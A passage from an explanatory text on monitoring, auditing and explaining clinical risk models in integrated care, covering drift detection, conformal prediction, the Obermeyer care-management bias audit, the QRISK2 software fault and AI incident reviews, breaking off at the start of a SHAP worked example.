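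These tests assume that records are independent, but in integrated care the same people appear month after month, so the ordinary calculation can be misleading. With large samples, the tests can also raise clear alarms about trivial changes. du Pisanie and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to 100,000 customers whose share of men had gone from 50% to 50.5%, and got a p-value of 0.15%. Testing many fields separately also adds false alarms, as checking many groups does.

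Noori and colleagues describe the closest real case to the invented service, at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict hospitalisation over a year and decide which chronically ill patients community nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023 its monitoring detected a shift in one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Investigators found that the laboratories had switched to a new testing kit in March. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction. After 18 months, the drift would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about one patient in 100. The monitoring had detected a real change, but the effect on patients was small because the test carried little weight in the model.

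### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An alarm that an input has changed does not show how much worse the predictions have become. Some methods try to estimate this from unlabelled data, but each depends on an assumption that drift can make false.

Importance weighting takes past cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble today's. If cᵢ is 1 when the prediction for past case i was right and 0 when it was wrong, then:

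estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = (share of such cases now) / (share of such cases then)

Suppose that before the software update the model put 80% of people living alone and 90% of everyone else on the right side of the cut-off, or 87% overall. After the update, the weights are 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 for people recorded as living alone and 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 for the others. The estimated accuracy is now 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 90% = 89%, which is two percentage points higher because a fault corrupted 2,000 records.

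The method assumes that people with the same recorded data have the same risk as before. That is false here, because the people recorded as living with someone now include 2,000 who live alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that performance estimation commonly relies on this assumption, and addresses the harder case where the population changes and the data quality fails at the same time. That combination must be fairly common in integrated care, since a service often takes on new groups of patients and new software together.

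Other methods use the model's own confidence. If the scores are still calibrated, the average score of the selected people is the share of them who will have an admission. A variant starts from past cases. If the model was right on 87% of them, it finds the confidence level that 87% of them exceeded, and the share of new cases above that level is the estimated accuracy. Both methods work as long as confidence falls when accuracy does. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such estimates for models that outline the heart on scans. Under natural changes in the scans, the average error in the estimated precision ran from about 7 to 56 points out of 100, depending on the method and the measure of confidence. An error of 7 points may be tolerable in a rough warning, but a hospital that picked the wrong method would be better off without an estimate.

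According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing methods for estimating performance rely entirely on the outputs of the model under test, and drift amplifies that model's biases. The paper's method adds a second, general-purpose model and measures how closely the first model's outputs match a blend of both models' outputs. It did better than representative earlier methods in the paper's experiments, but it cannot help where both models make the same mistake.

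*TRIAGE* (2026) recommends monitoring the distributions of inputs, predicted risks and confidence, and periodically checking the model on newly collected cases. It also advises doing this separately for each group.

### Drift without error, and error without drift

Clalit's alarm concerned a change that did little harm. Harmful changes can also go undetected. Suppose the council cuts home-care hours in April. The records of the 10,000 people look the same as in March, so every index stays near zero, but more people end up in hospital and the predictions become too low. Banks face the same problem in debt collection, where customers' recorded attributes can stay stable while inflation reduces their ability to pay.

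In experiments on clinical data, drift and error have sometimes occurred together, and each has also occurred without the other. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on radiographs. When its developers introduced images from a different equipment manufacturer, age group or hospital department, their drift test detected each change, and the model's AUROC fell every time.

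In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects 14 findings in chest radiographs, using 239,235 images from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their drift detector, which combined the images with the model's outputs, detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUROC barely changed. One reason for caution about the AUROC is that a program produced the "correct" answers by reading radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that program too.

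Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. The detector picked up the change when patients aged 18–35 replaced 5% of the sample, but inpatients or people over 65 had to replace 30% before it did so. The researchers could not explain the difference. The weaker detection of older patients is awkward for integrated care, which serves many people over 65. With 4,000 images, the detector picked up a 40% addition of men, but with 500 images it missed the addition at every level they tried. A practice with 500 patients on its list would face the same limitation.

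In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied the health records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs and did not need to know the patients' outcomes.

| Change | Detected? |
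|---|---|
| Age groups under 65 | yes, more strongly the younger the patients |
| Sex | no |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | no |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (heart failure) or D-dimer tests (blood clots) at one hospital | yes |
| Switch to a more sensitive troponin test (heart damage) at two hospitals | no |
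| COVID-19, whole period | no |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | yes, in April 2020 |

Missing the troponin upgrade is not necessarily a failure, since a detector that monitors outputs should not raise an alert if a new test does not change the predictions. The pandemic result shows that averaging over a long period can hide a short disruption. Several of the detected changes made predictions markedly less accurate. After the change in BNP testing, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. For younger patients in the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC rose by 0.07 while another accuracy measure, which gives more weight to finding the rare deaths, fell by 0.26. The AUROC alone would have hidden this problem, as it would have in the AEGIS sepsis test.

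One of the main results Subasri and colleagues report is that a model updated after drift alarms beat an unchanged one by 0.44 in AUROC during the pandemic. The updated model plausibly did better, but probably not by that much. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, although the model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the patient groups they reported.

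*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that drift and error are different. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two published models for reading chest radiographs, but only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

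They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To test which signals predicted harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The shift in the average predicted probability predicted it best, with less than half the error of a simple baseline. For losses in AUROC, that shift did worse than the baseline, and the internal monitor did better.

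The image changes were artificial, and both models fell short of the minimum accuracy Badea and his co-authors set in advance. However, two further models that passed a separate accuracy check showed the same separation. In those two models, the internal monitor also missed all six deliberate changes to the outputs, four of which the output monitor caught.

A service would benefit from running both kinds of monitor, with staff checking the data feed when the inputs shift and reviewing the people near the cut-off when the scores shift. How large a shift should trigger either response is largely unsettled, since *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, found that thresholds for action were incompletely specified. For planned software changes, Lu and colleagues suggest running the old and new versions of a model side by side for a while and alerting users when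 the predictions differ substantially. The invented service could do the same with its assessment form, and would have found the missing ticks within days.

### Flagging a single case

Stream checks are little help in judging one person's score, but a case manager can start by looking at how close that score is to the cut-off. If the scores are calibrated, one near the cut-off, such as 0.29 or 0.31, deserves a second look because a small error in the data would reverse the decision.

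A model may give a score of 0.45 after training on records of thousands of similar people, 45% of whom went into hospital, or of almost none. Developers can tell these cases apart by training, say, ten models on different samples of the same records. If all ten score the woman of 78 between 0.43 and 0.47, the estimate of her risk is stable, though whether she will go into hospital remains uncertain. If the scores range from 0.15 to 0.75, the 0.45 is little better than a guess. Similar scores are weaker evidence about reliability than widely different ones, however, because ten models trained on the same mistaken labels will all reproduce the mistake.

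Another approach ignores the prediction and measures how far a person's record lies from the training data. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the person's record as a list of numbers, μ is the average record and Σ describes how the fields vary together. A man of 35 with dementia and nine medicines would get a large D, even though his age and number of medicines are each ordinary for this service. The measure assumes that the training data form one roughly oval cloud, so a service that covers both young disabled adults and frail older people may need to calculate μ and Σ separately for each group.

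For images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a method that flags unfamiliar scans individually and charts them over time. Its tests included children's chest radiographs among adults', other body parts among chest images, and images from a different data source. These differences are fairly stark, whereas the unfamiliar element in a care record may be a single code that two organisations use differently, which hardly changes the record's distance from the training data. The system may also make a good prediction for an unfamiliar person, so a flag is only a reason to check.

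### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The service takes n people whose outcomes it already knows and whose records played no part in training the model. For each of them it calculates:

sᵢ = 1 − p̂(yᵢ)

where p̂(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high value means that the model had rated the outcome unlikely. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the service sorts these values and takes:

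q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of s₁, …, sₙ

The brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new person contains every outcome y for which 1 − p̂(y) ≤ q̂, and the guarantee is:

P(the true outcome is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, as long as the new person and the earlier people are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new person's value of s is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it has at least a 1 − α chance of being at or below q̂.

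With 999 past people and a target of 95%, q̂ is the 950th smallest value. If that value is 0.80, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.20. For the woman with a score of 0.45, both "admission" and "no admission" qualify, so the method gives no answer. For someone with a score of 0.05, only "no admission" qualifies.

A target of 90% would be useless for this service. Only 10% of the people it serves have an emergency admission in a year, so predicting "no admission" for everybody would meet the target. Even at 95%, the errors are very unevenly spread. Suppose that, besides the 300 people above 0.30, another 1,500 score between 0.20 and 0.30, and that nobody scores above 0.80. These 1,800 people get both outcomes in their set, and the other 8,200 get only "no admission". If about 500 of the 8,200 are admitted, coverage is 95%, but the method has missed about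 half of the 1,000 people who were admitted.

Groups of patients can lose out in the same way. Take a decision with a target of 90% and a group that makes up 5% of patients, perhaps people who cannot leave their homes. Coverage in that group can be as low as 60% if it is about 91.6% for everyone else:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 91.6% = 90%

In a service with 10,000 people, 200 of the 500 housebound people would get wrong sets, where a reader of the guarantee might have expected 50. The overall figure would not show this.

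The service can calibrate separately for each group and each outcome, which restores the guarantee for every group it has identified, provided it has enough past outcomes. With only 30 people in a group, actual coverage varies around the 90% target with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Dividing people into smaller groups never guarantees coverage for an individual. Drift can also void the guarantee altogether, because new records, such as those made after the faulty software update, are no longer exchangeable with last year's.

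### Handing uncertain cases to a person

The system abstains when it passes a case to a professional instead of giving a recommendation. The rule for abstaining can use any of the signals above, such as a set with two outcomes, wide disagreement among models or an unfamiliar record.

In the example, a rule based on two-outcome sets refers 1,800 people for human review. At 15 minutes each, that is 450 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The service has only 300 places. It could review only people with scores between 0.25 and 0.35, where a review is most likely to change who gets a place. This would take less time, but it would leave the machine to decide the cases whose scores look steadier.

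A review is worth the time only if the reviewer learns something that the model lacked. A nurse who rings the patient might find out that her sister has moved in, but will probably not do much better than the model by just reading the same fields. The service must also decide who makes the call. When several organisations share a patient, a case that the system hands to "the care team" can easily end up with nobody handling it.

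The number of abstentions is worth monitoring, but it can mislead. The faulty form lowers scores, so a person living alone who would have scored 0.22 scores 0.16 instead. Her set then shrinks from two outcomes to one, and she is removed from the review list. As a result, the workload falls and the system looks more certain after its data have got worse.

### Why confident errors get through

A 72-year-old man's record might show three medicines and no recent admissions, even though he left hospital last week after a serious fall, because that hospital sends no data to the service. His score is 0.04. Ten models agree on it to within a point or two because they all use the same record. The record is typical of a healthy man of his age, so a check for unfamiliar inputs does not flag it. The conformal set contains only "no admission", so the system does not abstain. One missing admission among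 10,000 people will not move the stability index either.

All these checks compare the man's record, or the model's output, with other records and outputs, without testing whether the record describes him accurately. They also don't test whether the model is predicting the right target. The pneumonia algorithm could be confident and consistent in rating people with asthma as low-risk, and a check for unfamiliar cases would probably not flag them, because asthma is common.

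Reviewing more of the uncertain cases would not help this man, since about 500 of the people admitted in the example had sets that contained only "no admission". Some of them were among the few in every hundred low-risk people who fall ill, and no check could have identified them. Others, like him, had a record that was wrong at the time. To find people with wrong records, the service needs information from outside the system, such as the other hospital's discharge list, a relative's account or a call to a random sample of people with low scores.

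## Auditing a system and tracing an error to its cause

Information from outside the system can also show that a model predicts the wrong thing. Outcome counts and monitoring alarms can't reveal this error because they rely on the outcome label being correct. An audit is a planned examination of a system for errors, including errors that affect only some groups of patients, and it can include checking the label itself. The best-known audit in health care examined a tool that selected people for extra coordinated care, much like the invented service's tool.

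### The audit of a care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

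Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and training target of one such algorithm, along with the patients' later health and costs. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

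The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race. The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score reflects need equally well in both groups, then:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here H is a measure of health, R is the score, and E is the average. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. These test results are important additional evidence because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often.

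When the researchers compared costs instead of health, Black and White patients with the same risk score had nearly equal costs. In the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm was therefore predicting cost, as its developers had trained it to do. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers linked to poverty, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, may contribute to the gap, as may discrimination and lower trust in health care. Their data do not show how much each contributes.

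Checking how accurately the model predicted cost could not have revealed the error. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care a year in one group and $2,000 in another. A person with four conditions in the first group and a person with five in the second would both cost $10,000. A perfect cost model would give them the same score, and their bills would match its predictions. More data or a better algorithm would only make the model reproduce the difference in spending more exactly. An auditor needs a measure of health separate from cost to see that the second person is sicker.

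Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows who would have been selected if illness had counted equally. It does not test who would have benefited most and, like the programmes themselves, is based on the assumption that the sickest people gain the most from extra care.

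Doctors' judgement did little to correct the selection. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant in their test (p = 0.83).

### What changing the label did

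The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
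| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost makes the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but nearly doubles the share of Black patients selected. An insurer that mainly wants to save money could still defend predicting cost, but this is much harder to defend for a programme whose stated aim is to find the people with the greatest need.

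After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, so the original finding was probably not peculiar to one hospital. A new label combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which was also the basis for measuring bias.

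New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm, which they identified as Impact Pro, was not discriminatory, or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that the company defended the product. An April 2026 article in HIT Consultant still promoted projected cost as a practical proxy for clinical severity, on the grounds that high expected cost is strongly correlated with complex needs. The data Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the same correlation, and it did not prevent the bias.

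The same problem could affect the invented service, which uses emergency admissions as its label. A woman who distrusts hospitals may stay at home with an illness that would send her neighbour to the emergency department. An auditor could take people with the same score and compare them using information that isn't in the label, such as district nurses' notes on who can wash and dress without help. A model that learns to set home-care hours from a council's past allocations needs a similar check, because some people may always have received too few hours.

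### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

Obermeyer and colleagues knew which groups they wanted to compare, but a service also needs a way to look for errors that nobody suspects. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method for auditing AI to medicine. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting materials, testing and reflection.

During scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for, what it should achieve and which outcomes are unacceptable. For the invented service, one unacceptable outcome might be a person losing their case manager because of a data fault.

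Mapping follows the data and the patient through the whole process, from a hospital's discharge record to the case manager's phone call. At each step the auditors list what could go wrong, how severe it would be and how often it might happen. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. In an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on radiographs, the auditor rated severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Applied to the invented service, with the two ratings multiplied, the list might begin like this:

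| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form leaves "lives alone" unticked | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One hospital's discharges stop arriving | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Software counts the same medicine twice | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The last two failures have the same product, but few people would find them equally worrying. Liu and colleagues warn that this number does not measure safety and should only help to decide what to examine first.

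Next, the auditors collect earlier test results, descriptions of the data, the model version and cases with known outcomes. They may not need the program code. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the outputs.

Auditors start testing by reviewing individual false positives and false negatives, alongside cases that the system got right, to find features that the errors share. In the hip-fracture audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled all cases with these abnormalities, including those the system had got right, and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

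Auditors also test groups chosen in advance. Age, sex and ethnicity are easy to check because most records contain them, but errors may be concentrated in a group that the records do not label. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest radiographs. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. A model in integrated care could make the same mistake if it relied on records showing that someone already had a case manager.

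Auditors test edge cases last, changing an input on purpose to see how the output responds. Researchers used such tests to show that left-right markers and the position of the shoulders could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs. In the invented service, an auditor could enter the same medicine under two names and see how much the score changes. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it for a bad reason. Auditors can sometimes discover this by inspecting the model itself.

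In the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do about the errors. Developers can retrain the model or change its cut-off, while a service that cannot alter the model can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it. For the hip-fracture system, Liu and colleagues considered excluding patients with deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem. They caution that excluding groups can create a two-tier service. In integrated care, this could easily exclude the people with the most complicated needs, whom the service exists to help.

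The article is a viewpoint with worked examples and does not compare audited systems with unaudited ones. But its hip-fracture example shows that examining individual errors can uncover a problem that is not apparent from the overall error rate of 2.5%.

### Searching automatically for groups with high error

Suppose the invented service has a second model, which sends each new referral to one of several teams. Staff later record whether it was the right team, and the model is wrong for 8% of referrals. An auditor can use a program to search for groups of referrals where the model is wrong more often.

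One method is to train a decision tree to predict the errors. The program finds the field that best separates wrong referrals from right ones, divides the referrals by that field, and repeats this within each part. It might arrive at a group such as people over 80 who were referred by a hospital and have no phone number on record. Other programs test every combination of fields. For images or free text, a clustering program can group similar cases, and a person then looks at what the clusters with many errors have in common.

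An automated search checks far more groups than a person would, so it also raises more false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no fields, there are 40 groups defined by one field and 760 defined by two. If the true error rate is the same in all 800 groups, a threshold of two standard errors will produce about 40 false alarms.

Some of these false alarms will look serious. If 800 separate groups of 50 people each have a true error rate of 8%, or four errors on average, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one group will have 11 or more errors, a rate of at least 22%.

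A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses many real problems in small groups. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at no more than about 5%, the program would have to flag only differences of at least about four standard errors. The auditor could instead search half of the referrals for groups with high error rates, then check the worst few groups in the other half. If a group's error rate is 22% in the first half and 9% in the second, the first figure was probably due to chance. Liu and colleagues likewise treat subgroup results as possible warnings that need confirmation in a large enough sample.

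Some groups will always be too small for reliable statistics. If the service has 30 clients who use sign language, someone can read all 30 referrals, probably in less time than it would take to debate the statistics. An automated search also cannot find a group that no field describes, such as people who cannot read the letters they receive. The results also depend on the label used to measure errors. Searching the care-management data for groups with inaccurate cost predictions would probably not have revealed the bias against Black patients.

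### Splitting a fall in performance into causes

A model's performance can also fall after it has passed an audit. In a post reproduced by OncoDaily (2025), the oncologist Ravi Parikh summarised a study of a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The score's performance fell between 2016 and 2021. To know what to repair, a service has to find out whether the model got worse or the patients changed.

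Suppose the referral model is wrong for 5% of simple cases and 20% of complex ones. At first 80% of cases are simple:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8%

A year later only 60% are simple, and the error rate for complex cases has risen to 25%:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 25% = 13%

The total has risen by five percentage points. To split the rise, the auditor calculates what the new mix of cases would have produced with the old error rates:

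0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 11%

The change in the mix therefore accounts for three points (8% to 11%), and worse predictions for two (11% to 13%). For any number of groups, the formula is:

change in error = Σ (w′ − w) e + Σ w′ (e′ − e)

Here w is a group's share of cases, e is its error rate, and a dash marks the later values. The first sum is the effect of the change in the mix of groups, and the second is the effect of worse predictions.

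The split between worse predictions and the changed mix of cases depends on the order of the calculation. If the auditor changes the error rate first and keeps the old mix, the total rises from 8% to 9%, so worse predictions account for one point and the mix for four. The two orders give different results because the higher error rate now affects twice as many complex cases. Some analysts average them, which gives 3.5 points for the mix and 1.5 for worse predictions. For a decision about repairs, changing the mix first is more useful because it shows what the service would gain today. If the model regained its old accuracy on complex cases, the error rate would fall from 13% to 11%.

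The service could only remove the other three points by making the model better at complex cases than it ever was, or by giving more of those cases to people. Retraining the model only to restore last year's accuracy would not bring the figure back to 8%.

The formula does not show why predictions for complex cases got worse. People with dementia may now make up more of this group, in which case part of the two points also comes from the change in the mix of patients, and the auditor should divide the group further. Staff may also have started to record some simple cases as complex, which would change the shares without any change in the patients. The auditor can check whether the predictions got worse around the time of a software update, a new form or the arrival of a new partner organisation. To test whether an update caused the decline, the auditor can then run old records through the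 new software and new records through the old version.

### The QRISK2 fault

A sound model can give wrong results because of the software around it. The QRISK2 formula estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and English family doctors use it when deciding whether to offer statins. ClinRisk developed the formula, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. In 2016 TPP found that the built-in calculator was misreading patients' records.

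*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (Digital Health, 2016) reports TPP's account of two faults. Some clinical codes were missing from the QRISK2 tool before TPP integrated it into SystmOne. TPP then made errors when translating QRISK2's codes from Read 2 into CTV3, the coding system used in SystmOne. The faults affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

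Geddes, who was head of primary care commissioning at NHS England, told practices in a letter that the scores may have been wrong since 2009 (*In full*). The faults had no effect on the score if a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details. The online version also worked correctly. A check of the formula would therefore have found nothing wrong, and a drift monitor would probably not have raised an alert if the faults had been there from the start. But someone could have found them by calculating a few hundred patients' scores with and without clearing the calculator and retyping the details, without waiting ten years to see who had a heart attack.

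TPP reported the problem to the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which handled health service data. The UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) learned of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May (Management in Practice, 2016). TPP disabled the calculator on the regulator's instructions. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed that the problem was fixed and described the overall risk to patients as low.

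Most scores changed little, but a small change mattered if it moved someone across a treatment threshold. Geddes's letter included advice from two national clinical directors to start by reviewing people who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

The corrected scores used current data, so a patient's score might have changed because the fault was fixed, or because she had grown older or started treatment. For patients on statins whose new score was below 10%, nobody could know what the score would have been without the drug. The clinical directors advised doctors to discuss this uncertainty with these patients and let them choose between continuing the statin and stopping it for a trial period.

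The Information Centre traced patients who had since moved to practices that used other software, and sent their old and new scores to their current doctors. This would be harder in an integrated service, because a hospital, a council and a charity may each have acted on the same score. The service can tell them all that the score was wrong only if the log records who received it.

Ardens, which supplies tools for general practice software, still cites the incident as a reason to be cautious about building the newer QRISK3 into practice systems.

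### Reviewing cases and reporting incidents

Error rates do not explain why one patient almost received a dangerous dose. Surgeons discuss such events at morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a case without assigning blame and agree on what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar conferences for errors and near-misses involving AI.

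The professional who reports a case records which tool they used, what they entered, what it produced and what a safe answer would have been. They also describe what happened next, any actual or possible harm, and how someone noticed the problem. Investigators then add the model version, its settings, the source of the data and the logs, and check whether staff were using the tool for its approved purpose. If some of this information is missing, they continue the review and treat the gap as a weakness to correct.

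Reviewers classify each case by its trigger, failure mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. In one example, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks her new family doctor for more methotrexate. Patients normally take this drug once a week for arthritis, and taking it every day can be fatal. The records from her previous clinic omit the dosing frequency, but her bottle is labelled "daily". A language model recommends a refill with daily dosing.

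The trigger is the incomplete record, the mechanism is the model's acceptance of the label, and the effect on care is a dangerous recommendation. As corrective action, Mui and colleagues propose a fixed software rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. This error is typical of integrated care because it begins with information lost between two organisations. Retraining the model might not help the next patient whose record is incomplete.

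Nobody has tested whether these conferences prevent errors. Mui and colleagues applied their classification to five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 entries. But the agreement is hard to judge, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the entries are phrases rather than choices from a fixed list. Conferences will miss cases in which nobody suspects the AI system. For example, the man with a score of 0.04, whose hospital stay was never reported to the service, would not complain because he did not know he should have received a phone call.

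Some failures must also be reported to regulators. American manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't show how often people used the device. Afdideh and colleagues pointed out that they also don't capture gradual decline at all.

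In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition includes failures that could have led to death or serious harm, so a manufacturer may have to report a failure even if a nurse caught it before it harmed the patient. Liu and colleagues also want near-misses reported, because another hospital using the same system may not have the same safeguard. The EU's AI Act includes a similar duty for providers of high-risk AI systems.

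These rules work best for events that someone can recognise. The care-management algorithm ran as designed, and a patient who was never offered extra help had no obvious incident to report. A council's tool for setting home-care hours may not be a medical device, in which case the device rules would not cover it. Services should therefore not take a lack of incident reports as evidence that a system is safe.

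### Who can investigate

An organisation that can find an error often cannot correct it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with one hospital's data and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The hospital could have changed how it used the scores, but only the manufacturer could change the product for all its customers. TPP could repair the QRISK2 software, but family doctors had to decide what the new scores meant for their patients.

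Mui and colleagues recommend that a health care institution have a review group independent of the developers and suppliers, with the authority to assign corrective actions to clinical staff, IT departments and suppliers. But in integrated care, a hospital's review group cannot order the council to change its assessment form, so the partners would need to agree in advance who leads an investigation and whose decisions bind the others.

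The group also needs members who know how each organisation keeps its records. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) discusses a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. Important information was missing from most of the clinic's files, but its staff could make sense of them because they knew the people and procedures involved. A hospital analyst could misread a blank field in a council's record, which might mean "no", "not asked" or "see the other form". A social worker may be able to tell at once which it means.

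Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out an audit, since few people have both the clinical and the technical skills. They want developers to let users submit their own test cases. A service could make this a condition of purchase, along with access to the system's logs and notice of every new version. If a supplier refuses, the service can still compare the system's scores with its patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, as long as its partners share the necessary records.

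## How an explanation of a single decision is produced

Auditors look for patterns across many decisions, but a case manager usually wants to know how the system produced one person's score. Several methods can explain a single score, though each explains something slightly different about it.

### One decision or the whole model

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls an account of one prediction a local explanation and an account of the whole model a global one. A global explanation of the invented service's model might rank age first, because age affects everybody's score, but most of the 78-year-old woman's 0.45 may still come from her recent hospital stay. A service deciding whether to buy the model needs the global explanation, and her case manager needs the local one. *Contextual Semantic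 Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (Sun, 2026) provides both, using one method to rank the inputs overall and another to explain individual predictions, though only on a single public dataset.

Some models, called interpretable models, are simple enough to read directly, such as a score that adds two points for a recent admission and one for living alone. A more complex model needs a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the output. Holm and colleagues point out that one can in principle follow every calculation in a neural network from the inputs to the output. However, nobody can put those calculations into ordinary language.

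An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful, meaning that it describes how the model produced the output. A post-hoc explanation can be clear and still be unfaithful.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to the output. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is common in mental health research. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) found it in 70% of 20 studies on detecting depression.

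SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is 0.35, the difference between the woman's score of 0.45 and the average score of 0.10.

Suppose the model uses only three facts about her: a recent admission (A), living alone (L) and many medicines (M). The method first works out the average output when some of these facts have her values and the others vary as they do in the population:

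| Facts held at her values | Average output |
|---|---|
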